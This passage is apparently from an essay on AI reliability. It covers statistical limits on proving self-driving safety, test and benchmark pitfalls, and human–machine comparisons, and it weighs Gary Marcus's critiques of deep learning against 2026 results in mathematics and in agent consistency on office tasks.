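| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, it would take 215 billion miles to show it. Waymo's record of more than 270 million driverless miles is ample to show a large difference in injuries. For deaths, it would be about enough to support only the weakest of these claims, and only if no one had died.

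The human death rate that self-driving cars are compared with also changes. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars protected people better in crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would also need other methods, such as simulations and tests of chosen scenarios.

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble the test. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the statistical guarantee for a test score covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the test data. Suppose a delivery robot fails in one out of every 100 encounters with a flooded path. In the city where it is tested, it meets a flood once in ten million trips, so it will very probably complete three million trips without a failure, and its makers will correctly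 claim a failure rate below one in a million for that city. If it then moves to a wetter city, where it meets a flood once in a thousand trips, it will fail on one trip in 100,000, which is ten times the claimed limit.

A software update also breaks the link between past successes and reliability, as with Waymo's cars. A lack of independence between the successes breaks it too, because a million frames from one afternoon's drive contain much less information than a million frames from a million drives.

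Grote and colleagues add that a developer can rely on a test set only once. If engineers use it to choose between models, the winner's score will be too high. Suppose engineers test 20 models on the same 1,000 questions, and each model's true accuracy is 90%. Chance alone will spread the scores by about a percentage point either way, and if the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score nearly 92%. The problem is worse with public benchmarks, because many companies use the same questions to choose between models.

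### Ordinary samples and collections of failures

A random sample of ordinary use gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but it will usually miss rare failures. If a product fails badly once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 typical uses has a 90% chance of containing no such failure. A deliberate collection of hard cases, such as the Last Translation Benchmark or WildASR, shows that certain mistakes happen but not how often users run into them.

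Engineers can combine the two kinds of evidence. Lohn suggested sorting inputs into rough bands, from familiar to very unfamiliar, then estimating how often each band comes up and how well the system does in it. With made-up figures, the sum might look like this:

| Inputs | Share of use | Error rate | Added to the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 1% | 0.95 points |
| Slightly unfamiliar | 4% | 5% | 0.20 points |
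| Very unfamiliar | 1% | 40% | 0.40 points |
| All | 100% | | 1.55 points |

The very unfamiliar inputs are 1% of use but cause a quarter of the errors. A random sample of 1,000 inputs would contain about ten of them, too few to give a useful error rate. If engineers collect 1,000 such inputs on purpose, they can measure the 40% error rate to within about three percentage points, and they can get the 1% share from records of real use. Engineers can only test conditions that somebody has thought of, so they still need random samples from real use, which sometimes contain failures that nobody expected.

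Mistakes in a test also limit how low an error rate it can establish. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system will score 98%, so the test can't establish an error rate of one in a thousand. Rabanser and colleagues used a test in which AI agents handle customer service for an airline, and left out 24 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Every agent's accuracy improved significantly on the remaining 26. The agents' confidence estimates also looked better, since an agent that correctly reports solving a task appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

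### Averages, groups and repeated tries

A product with 95% accuracy might work equally well for everyone, or it might be 97% accurate for nine tenths of its users and 77% accurate for the rest (0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%). The smaller group would then get an error in almost one use out of four. The same people would be affected every time, as children are when speech recognisers transcribe them badly, and the average doesn't show that the errors are concentrated on them.

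A model that is fair at launch may not stay fair. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that predicts which loan applicants will default. It starts out fair, but within months better-off applicants learn how to look creditworthy, and marginalised groups end up paying higher interest. The company has to compare the groups again after launch because applicants adapt to the model.

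Averages can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam coming off them. The questions come in 136 families, and the four in each family differ only in details such as names or layout. Kelly's team gave each model six tries at every question and calculated the chance that it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers.

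The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 86%. Much of that drop follows from the stricter test. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The five models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it got right only on some tries.

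Intermittent and consistent errors call for different remedies. If a model answers a question correctly on five tries out of six, a product can run the model several times and take the most common answer. This does not help with a question the model always gets wrong, just as extra camera frames do not help a self-driving car that cannot recognise a particular pedestrian.

Many of the failures were also hard to foresee. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right on every try. In one family about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. The models answered that question wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three in a combined 11 of 324. Kelly's team had checked that all four questions followed the same logic and had clear answers. This pattern is very close to what Marcus meant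 by "pointillistic" intelligence, and it persists in the strongest models of late 2026.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it, so the 86% is not an error rate for easy questions in general, though most of the 18 models came out after the questions had been collected. Not every product needs 16 right answers in a row, either. The single-try score is the better guide for someone who asks one question and can check the answer, while the strict score is more relevant to a company that runs the same simple task thousands of times a day without anyone checking the results.

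Consistency alone is not enough either. Rabanser and colleagues score it for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of tries that succeed. A system that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1. A system that always fails at a task is at least predictable, so a company can avoid using it for that task.

### Comparing machines with people

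A machine's error rate often looks different when compared with a person's. Kelly's team asked four people to answer one question from each family with only pen and paper. They were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people got right. On the full set of candidate questions, people scored 80.3%. Nobody gave people the 16-answer test, where they would surely have made mistakes too.

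People and models also made different mistakes. People were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on maths and rule-following, while the models were most accurate on maths and least accurate on pictures. A person checking a model's work will therefore catch some errors easily, but comparing the two averages doesn't show this.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that many comparisons of this kind are unfair. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. Performance can fall short of competence for superficial reasons. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they stare for longer when psychologists show them an object that floats without support. This suggests that they did expect it to fall and simply have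 clumsy hands. By contrast, researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language so that its vocal tract would not hold it back, and it still never learned the grammar, so it probably lacked the competence.

Machines and people work under different limits too. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while an image network receives the whole picture in equal detail. A network may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually describe a picture in their own words. Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, and matching the tasks before drawing conclusions from differences in behaviour.

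Firestone asks whether machines process the world as people do, a question he separates from the engineering one. Someone who buys a translation needs the right words on the page, so a system that has learned the right word but writes a different one has still failed. Competence matters more for predicting how a system will perform next. If a recogniser fails because the recording is too quiet, turning up the volume may fix the problem, but it won't help if the recogniser has never learned the language. The cause of a success matters for the same reason. The network that sorted stars from moons by their position may fail when the positions change.

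For the same reason, a scientifically fair test can be the wrong test for a buyer. Kelly's team banned calculators because the models had no tools, but accountants normally use them. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* makes a related point about driving, noting that an algorithm never tires, while a human driver has knowledge that an algorithm trained only to spot pedestrians lacks. A buyer should test the product as it will be used and compare it with the people or older software it would replace, working as they normally do.

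Critics can also easily judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Human translators and note-takers make many errors too, and a machine's error counts against it only to the extent that the alternative would have avoided it.

Once someone has measured both sides, the choice depends on cost. Suppose a human transcript of a hearing costs $60 and contains two serious errors, while an automatic one costs $1 and contains five. If a serious error costs $10 to correct, the human transcript costs $80 in total and the automatic one $51. If it costs $100, the totals are $260 and $501. The automatic transcript is cheaper overall when correcting an error costs less than about $20. When the alternative is no transcript, even a poor one may be worth having.

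Human and machine error rates do not show whether the errors all fall on the same cases. Lohn observes that human operators vary, which gives some protection against everybody failing at once. If 1,000 doctors each overlook a different rare disease, most patients with any one of these diseases will still find a doctor who recognises it. If 1,000 clinics install the same model and it overlooks one disease, it will miss that disease at every clinic. On the other hand, engineers can test one model far more thoroughly than anyone could test 1,000 doctors, and they can correct a fault everywhere with one update.

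### Robust to what, and by how much

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what a claim of robustness or reliability amounts to. Freiesleben and Grote argue that nothing is simply robust. A full claim has four parts, namely the thing that should stay stable, the thing that changes, the range of changes, and how much loss is tolerable. In a simplified form, a system's accuracy A is robust if

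|A(normal conditions) − A(m)| ≤ α, for every condition m in the range

where α is the tolerance. Take a recogniser with a 4% word error rate in a quiet room, 6% over a phone line and 16% in a restaurant. With a tolerance of three percentage points, it is robust to phone lines and brittle in restaurants. Critics and defenders can both be right about it, provided that they are talking about different conditions.

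The requirement applies "for every condition", so a system with a small average loss over ten kinds of noise is not robust if one of them ruins its output. How much loss is tolerable depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote allow much less for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan discuss computational reliabilism, a theory close to the defenders' argument from working products. On this theory, a user is justified in trusting a model's output if the model has a history of correct outputs, even if nobody understands its inner workings. But that history is only one of the theory's four safeguards. The others are formal checks and benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, and the judgement of experts in the field. A defender who points to years of good service has supplied only the first,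 and the critics' complaint is mostly about the tests under varied conditions.

The theory assumes that a field has settled standards for using such tools and judging their results, but a new model can unsettle those standards. Judges, for example, still disagree about how much weight to give a computer's estimate of the risk that someone will reoffend.

The necessary range of tests is also open to dispute. Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman that a process need only be reliable in circumstances similar to the actual ones, as long as their range is wide enough to show that its success is not accidental. This seems about right for narrow applications. For example, a bank's voice assistant should understand a customer who has a cold, but it doesn't need to understand singing.

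The same paper distinguishes a model's predictions from the decisions people make with them. A doctor may ignore a correct warning or accept a wrong one, so an accurate model does not guarantee better treatment. Ideally, researchers would run a randomised trial that compares doctors who have the model with doctors who do not.

### A procedure for judging a product

Suppose a pharmacy wants a speech recogniser to take repeat prescriptions over the phone. The figures here are invented, but the steps would suit most narrow applications.

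1. **Define the failure that matters and estimate its cost.** A misheard "please" is harmless. The serious failure is a patient receiving the wrong drug, which might cost thousands of dollars or a life.
2. **Set a limit, using the present service as a guide.** If staff now send out the wrong drug once in 20,000 orders, the new system should do so less often.
3. **Find out what conditions the product will meet, and how often.** Freiesleben and Grote suggest asking whether these conditions match the training data, whether they will change over time, whether people will try to exploit the system, and whether the system itself will change how people behave. The pharmacy's recordings show that 2% of calls are very noisy.
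4. **Test each condition and each group of callers separately, with repeats.** The recogniser picks the wrong drug in 0.2% of all orders but in 5% of the noisy ones. Noisy calls therefore account for 0.02 × 5% = 0.1% of orders, or half of all the errors.
5. **Add safeguards and test the whole system.** Passing noisy calls to staff cuts the rate to about one in 1,000. If callers catch nine errors in ten when the system reads the order back, it falls to one in 10,000. If a check against the patient's records catches nine tenths of the rest, it falls to one in 100,000. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which may be untrue of callers who are confused or hard of hearing.
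6. **Collect enough evidence for the claim.** To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 20,000, the pharmacy needs about 60,000 orders without a serious error, or about 95,000 if there is one. Until then, a pharmacist should check every order.
7. **Decide in advance what will restart the test.** A new version of the recogniser should do so, and so should a new phone system or a branch in a town where many callers speak another language.

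## Whether success in narrow tasks carries over to open-ended ones

In a second argument, critics accept that deep learning products work, but say that recognising speech and ranking films are closed-ended problems, with plentiful examples and a limited range of answers. They conclude that success at these problems is no evidence that deep learning can handle open-ended language, reasoning or common sense.

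### The dry cleaner's and the broken bottle

In 2018 Marcus gave examples of questions that "no training set" would answer, such as how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. He also considered common sense a weakness of deep learning, and asked whether a polyester shirt would do as a salad ingredient and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning, and he thought it would be of little help.

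Two years later, Marcus tried them on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In one passage, someone leaves clothes at the dry cleaner's, has not yet collected them and asks where they are. GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". In another, two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, and GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. It also wrote that if you break a glass bottle of water, "the water will probably roll".

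The first two answers are a place and a number, as they should be, but both are wrong. Marcus argued that GPT-2 failed because it had no internal model of the situation it was writing about. A video game has such a model, because it stores where each character is and what they are carrying, and updates this after every move. Marcus predicted that without detailed models of that sort, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2".

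Marcus used the same distinction against Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods with plenty of computing power beat hand-built knowledge in the long run. Marcus pointed out that Sutton's examples were games, object classification and speech recognition, which are all closed-ended. None resembled the Apollo 13 emergency, when engineers had to solve an air filter problem while the astronauts were running out of air.

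In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, wrote in a passage Marcus quotes that AI systems did extremely well on specific tasks but could not "repurpose themselves to deal with novel tasks" without a lot of help from researchers. He also argued that developers can achieve skill at almost any single task with enough data, so such skill is weak evidence of a system's own ability to adapt. On this view, good speech recognisers and film recommenders are evidence of their engineers' ability, and the next problem will again need engineers to solve it.

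### Whether translation was ever closed-ended

Defenders can reply that translation never had a limited set of output categories. A system that builds a sentence from 20 pieces of text, picking each from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs. Marcus described open-ended language understanding as a mapping from a potentially infinite range of sentences to an equally vast array of meanings. Translation is close to this, and he listed machine translation among the field's major advances.

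This reply refutes the idea that an unlimited range of inputs and outputs is an obstacle in itself. It is much weaker evidence of common sense. A system can translate the whole passage about the dry cleaner's into perfect French, including the question, without working out where the clothes are. Marcus had noticed a similar difference in reading tests. Networks did fairly well when a passage stated the answer, but far worse when they had to combine the text with background knowledge.

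"Open-ended" can therefore mean either that the possible sentences are unlimited or that the task requires inferences beyond the text. Translation is always open-ended in the first sense, but only occasionally in the second. The sentence about two nurses who share a men's sprint record does require such an inference, and leading systems still mistranslated it in 2026. In 2018 a critic could consistently accept that translation worked and still doubt that deep learning would acquire common sense. But the critic could not base that doubt on the claim that deep learning needs a limited set of answers, since translation has no such limit.

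### From GPT-2 to the Unique Games Conjecture

General-purpose language models have since taken over much of the narrow work. They now outperform specialised systems in translation, while neither kind is clearly ahead in speech recognition. Chollet's complaint no longer holds for these tasks, because a user can switch one model from transcribing to translating just by asking.

These models also work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

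The most surprising results are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture has consequences for problems such as Max Cut, the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard method guarantees about 88% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists.

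In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has certified the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper horribly written but said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". Inventing a new code is hard to describe as filling in between known cases. The model also solved a problem that Aaronson had posed with Greg Kuperberg in 2007, about building quantum operations with the help of a classical function. The answer was the opposite of what most experts expected, so the model can't have got it by repeating the majority view.

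Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) describes how Dor Minzer of MIT, who had spent seven years on related questions, heard rumours of OpenAI's proof and hurried out a 95-page paper with two students, proving a weaker theorem than OpenAI's. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after their release because of sign errors and patched another 14. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with help from Anthropic's Claude.

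### What became of the predictions

| Marcus's claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning lies essentially outside the scope of deep learning (2018) | Wrong. Language models easily answer questions like the one about the carrot. |
| Deep learning lacks a way to learn a concept from a verbal definition (2018) | No longer true. A model can use a new word as soon as someone defines it. |
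| Open-ended language understanding needs a different kind of solution (2018) | Largely wrong. Networks trained on text now do most of this work. |
| In open-ended domains, results are invariably too spotty to be reliable (2020) | Too strong, but still true of many tasks that agents do unsupervised. |
| Deep learning has no general solution to the problem of inputs outside the training data (2018) | Still true. |

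Some of these described the field at the time, and Marcus put "thus far" in most of his 2018 headings. But he also made forecasts. In 2020 he considered improving GPT-2 with more data and a better network design, and concluded that "a more fundamental rethink is required." Language models have since improved much more than he expected, through more data, better designs and a good deal of further training.

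His prediction that systems without internal models would forever resemble GPT-2 is harder to judge, because it depends on whether today's networks have detailed models of the world. These networks are nothing like GPT-2, so the prediction was wrong if they lack such models. If they have them, the prediction hasn't been refuted, but the models came from training and nobody had to design them.

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus judged that his own 2022 Nautilus essay had been "right on the money". He counted self-driving cars in its favour because, he said, there was still no commercial rollout. That argument no longer holds, since Waymo now provides half a million rides a week. He concluded more broadly that large language models "on their own" were not the route to artificial general intelligence, though he did not think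 the goal impossible.

### Whether this is still deep learning alone

Much now depends on the words "on their own". In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus points to a 3,167-line file at the centre of Claude Code, a programming agent whose source code leaked in 2026. The file consists largely of hand-written if-then rules, with 486 branch points. Marcus calls Claude Code neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and says it vindicates what he has argued for 25 years. He says the same of any model that runs code to get an answer.

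Marcus (2026) makes a similar argument about mathematics in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. He calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but points out that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. The work also relied on the proof checker Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that Lean can check. Biology and business have nothing comparable, so he doubts that the method will generalise. He compares the result to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else.

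The comparison with Deep Blue is unconvincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and translates. But Marcus is right that the leading systems are not deep learning alone. Lean can reject a false proof, but a person or another system has to find a correct one. Proof checkers and if-then rules had existed for decades without producing a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and it was mainly the networks that changed, which suggests that they deserve most of the credit. These hybrids are also some way from the remedy Marcus proposed in 2020, which included structured knowledge and explicit models of the world. He describes neurosymbolic AI as only the starting point.

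His criticism of OpenAI's release is stronger. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he complains that the company disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He writes that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean with no generality. The failure rate matters because a list of 300 solved problems looks the same whether the model attempted 400 or 40,000, and the model is dependable only in the first case.

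Claim (c), that deep learning alone cannot yield general intelligence, is still open because few people now try to use deep learning alone. It also matters much less in practice, because engineers can give a network a calculator or a proof checker if it needs one.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

The charge that deep learning is brittle has held up best on reliability. In 2026 several groups measured how consistently agents succeed, separately from their average success rate.

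*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up and changes records in a database. Software then checks whether the agent made every necessary change and no others. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times.

| Model | Average success on one run | Tasks completed on all 20 runs |
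|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would complete only 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. It actually completed 47.5% of them 20 times in a row, so it is dependable on nearly half of the tasks, and most of its failures are on the rest. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra is dependable on far more tasks. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, so on about three quarters of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Many failed runs ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the database, so an employee who saw only the end of the conversation could easily think the job was done.

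Other tests found the same pattern. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them on every repeat. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of the combinations of agent set-up and task produced a finished run on some attempts but not others.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months, the newest from mid-2026, on customer service and general research tasks. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only moderately in customer service and hardly at all in the research tasks. The agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool that failed to respond, but many were more sensitive to changes in the wording of their instructions, even when the meaning stayed the same. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in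 more ways.

Part of this lack of progress comes from the scoring, which gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success. An old model that fails a task on all five runs scores 1 for consistency, while a new one that succeeds on four of the five scores only 0.36, although most users would prefer the new one. As models start to solve harder tasks some of the time, their measured consistency can fall. Inconsistency is still a real problem, though, for a customer whose booking goes wrong on the fifth run.

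### Errors over a hundred steps

Unreliability does more damage in long tasks. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability q, that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = qⁿ

If a system has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step it is about 90%, and at 99.99% it is 99%. An improvement that would be barely noticeable in a one-step task can therefore make a long task feasible.

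Under this formula, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a half-life of about 69 steps, meaning that its chance of success halves with every 69 steps the task requires. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that published results for agents fitted a constant failure rate well, when the rate was measured per minute of the time a human would need for the task. In 2026 he withdrew the idea and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

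*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against task length cannot settle whether success in narrow tasks carries over to open-ended ones, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of error per step on half of its tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. Over 10 steps it succeeds at 79% of its tasks. If all tasks shared one constant failure rate, that result would imply 10% success over 100 steps, but the true figure is 46%, nearly all of it from the easy tasks. The failure rate seems to fall with length even though it is constant within each task.

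Zhao also tested whether what comes later in a task changes how hard its early steps are. In four experiments with two open models, doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy on the steps that the short and long versions shared. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists that the models had to handle. If this is true of agents generally, engineers who measure accuracy on short tasks and apply the formula will overestimate success on long ones.

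Checking and recovery make agents more likely to succeed at long tasks. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, but a test catches nine errors in ten and the agent then corrects them. The rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1% per step, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. This is one reason agents do well at programming, where they can run the code and see whether it works.

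A reliable check on the final result also helps, even if the agent never corrects itself. If each independent attempt has a 37% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or about 99%, and the check will identify a successful one.

That probably explains much of the contrast between proving famous theorems and mishandling bookings. With Lean, one correct proof in many attempts is enough, and the failures waste only computing time. An office agent's first attempt usually takes effect, and nobody can simply rerun a refund that has gone to the wrong customer. The share of tasks that Kimi-K3 completed at least once, 93.9%, is therefore not the most relevant score for office work. These results fit well with Marcus's view that verification helps mathematics more than other fields. Companies can make office work easier to verify, though, by adding checks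 of their own, such as reading an order back to the customer before acting on it.

### What the products of 2018 could have told anyone

Recommendation offered almost no evidence about open-ended reasoning, since most of its errors do little harm and simple methods already worked fairly well. Speech recognition offered little more, because Marcus had named it as a task that suited deep learning, so both sides expected deep learning to succeed at it.

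Success in translation was a clue that deep learning might also work on open-ended tasks, because it showed that networks could produce an unlimited range of fluent sentences. Translation also contributed directly to GPT-2 and its successors, which use the Transformer, a network design that had its first success in translation in 2017.

Success in translation was only weak evidence that deep learning would master open-ended reasoning. Suppose someone in 2018 thought that good machine translation was 90% likely if deep learning was going to master such reasoning, and 60% likely if it was not. If they began at 50%, good translation should have raised their estimate to 60%. A year later, GPT-2 produced fluent text but lost track of facts such as where someone's laundry was, and that failure should have lowered the estimate again.

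The evidence that overturned Marcus's predictions came almost entirely from later models doing open-ended work. People who defended deep learning in 2018 by pointing to working products were largely right about where it was heading, but those products gave them little reason to be confident. The same caution applies to anyone who now infers from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an agent can handle customers' bookings unsupervised.
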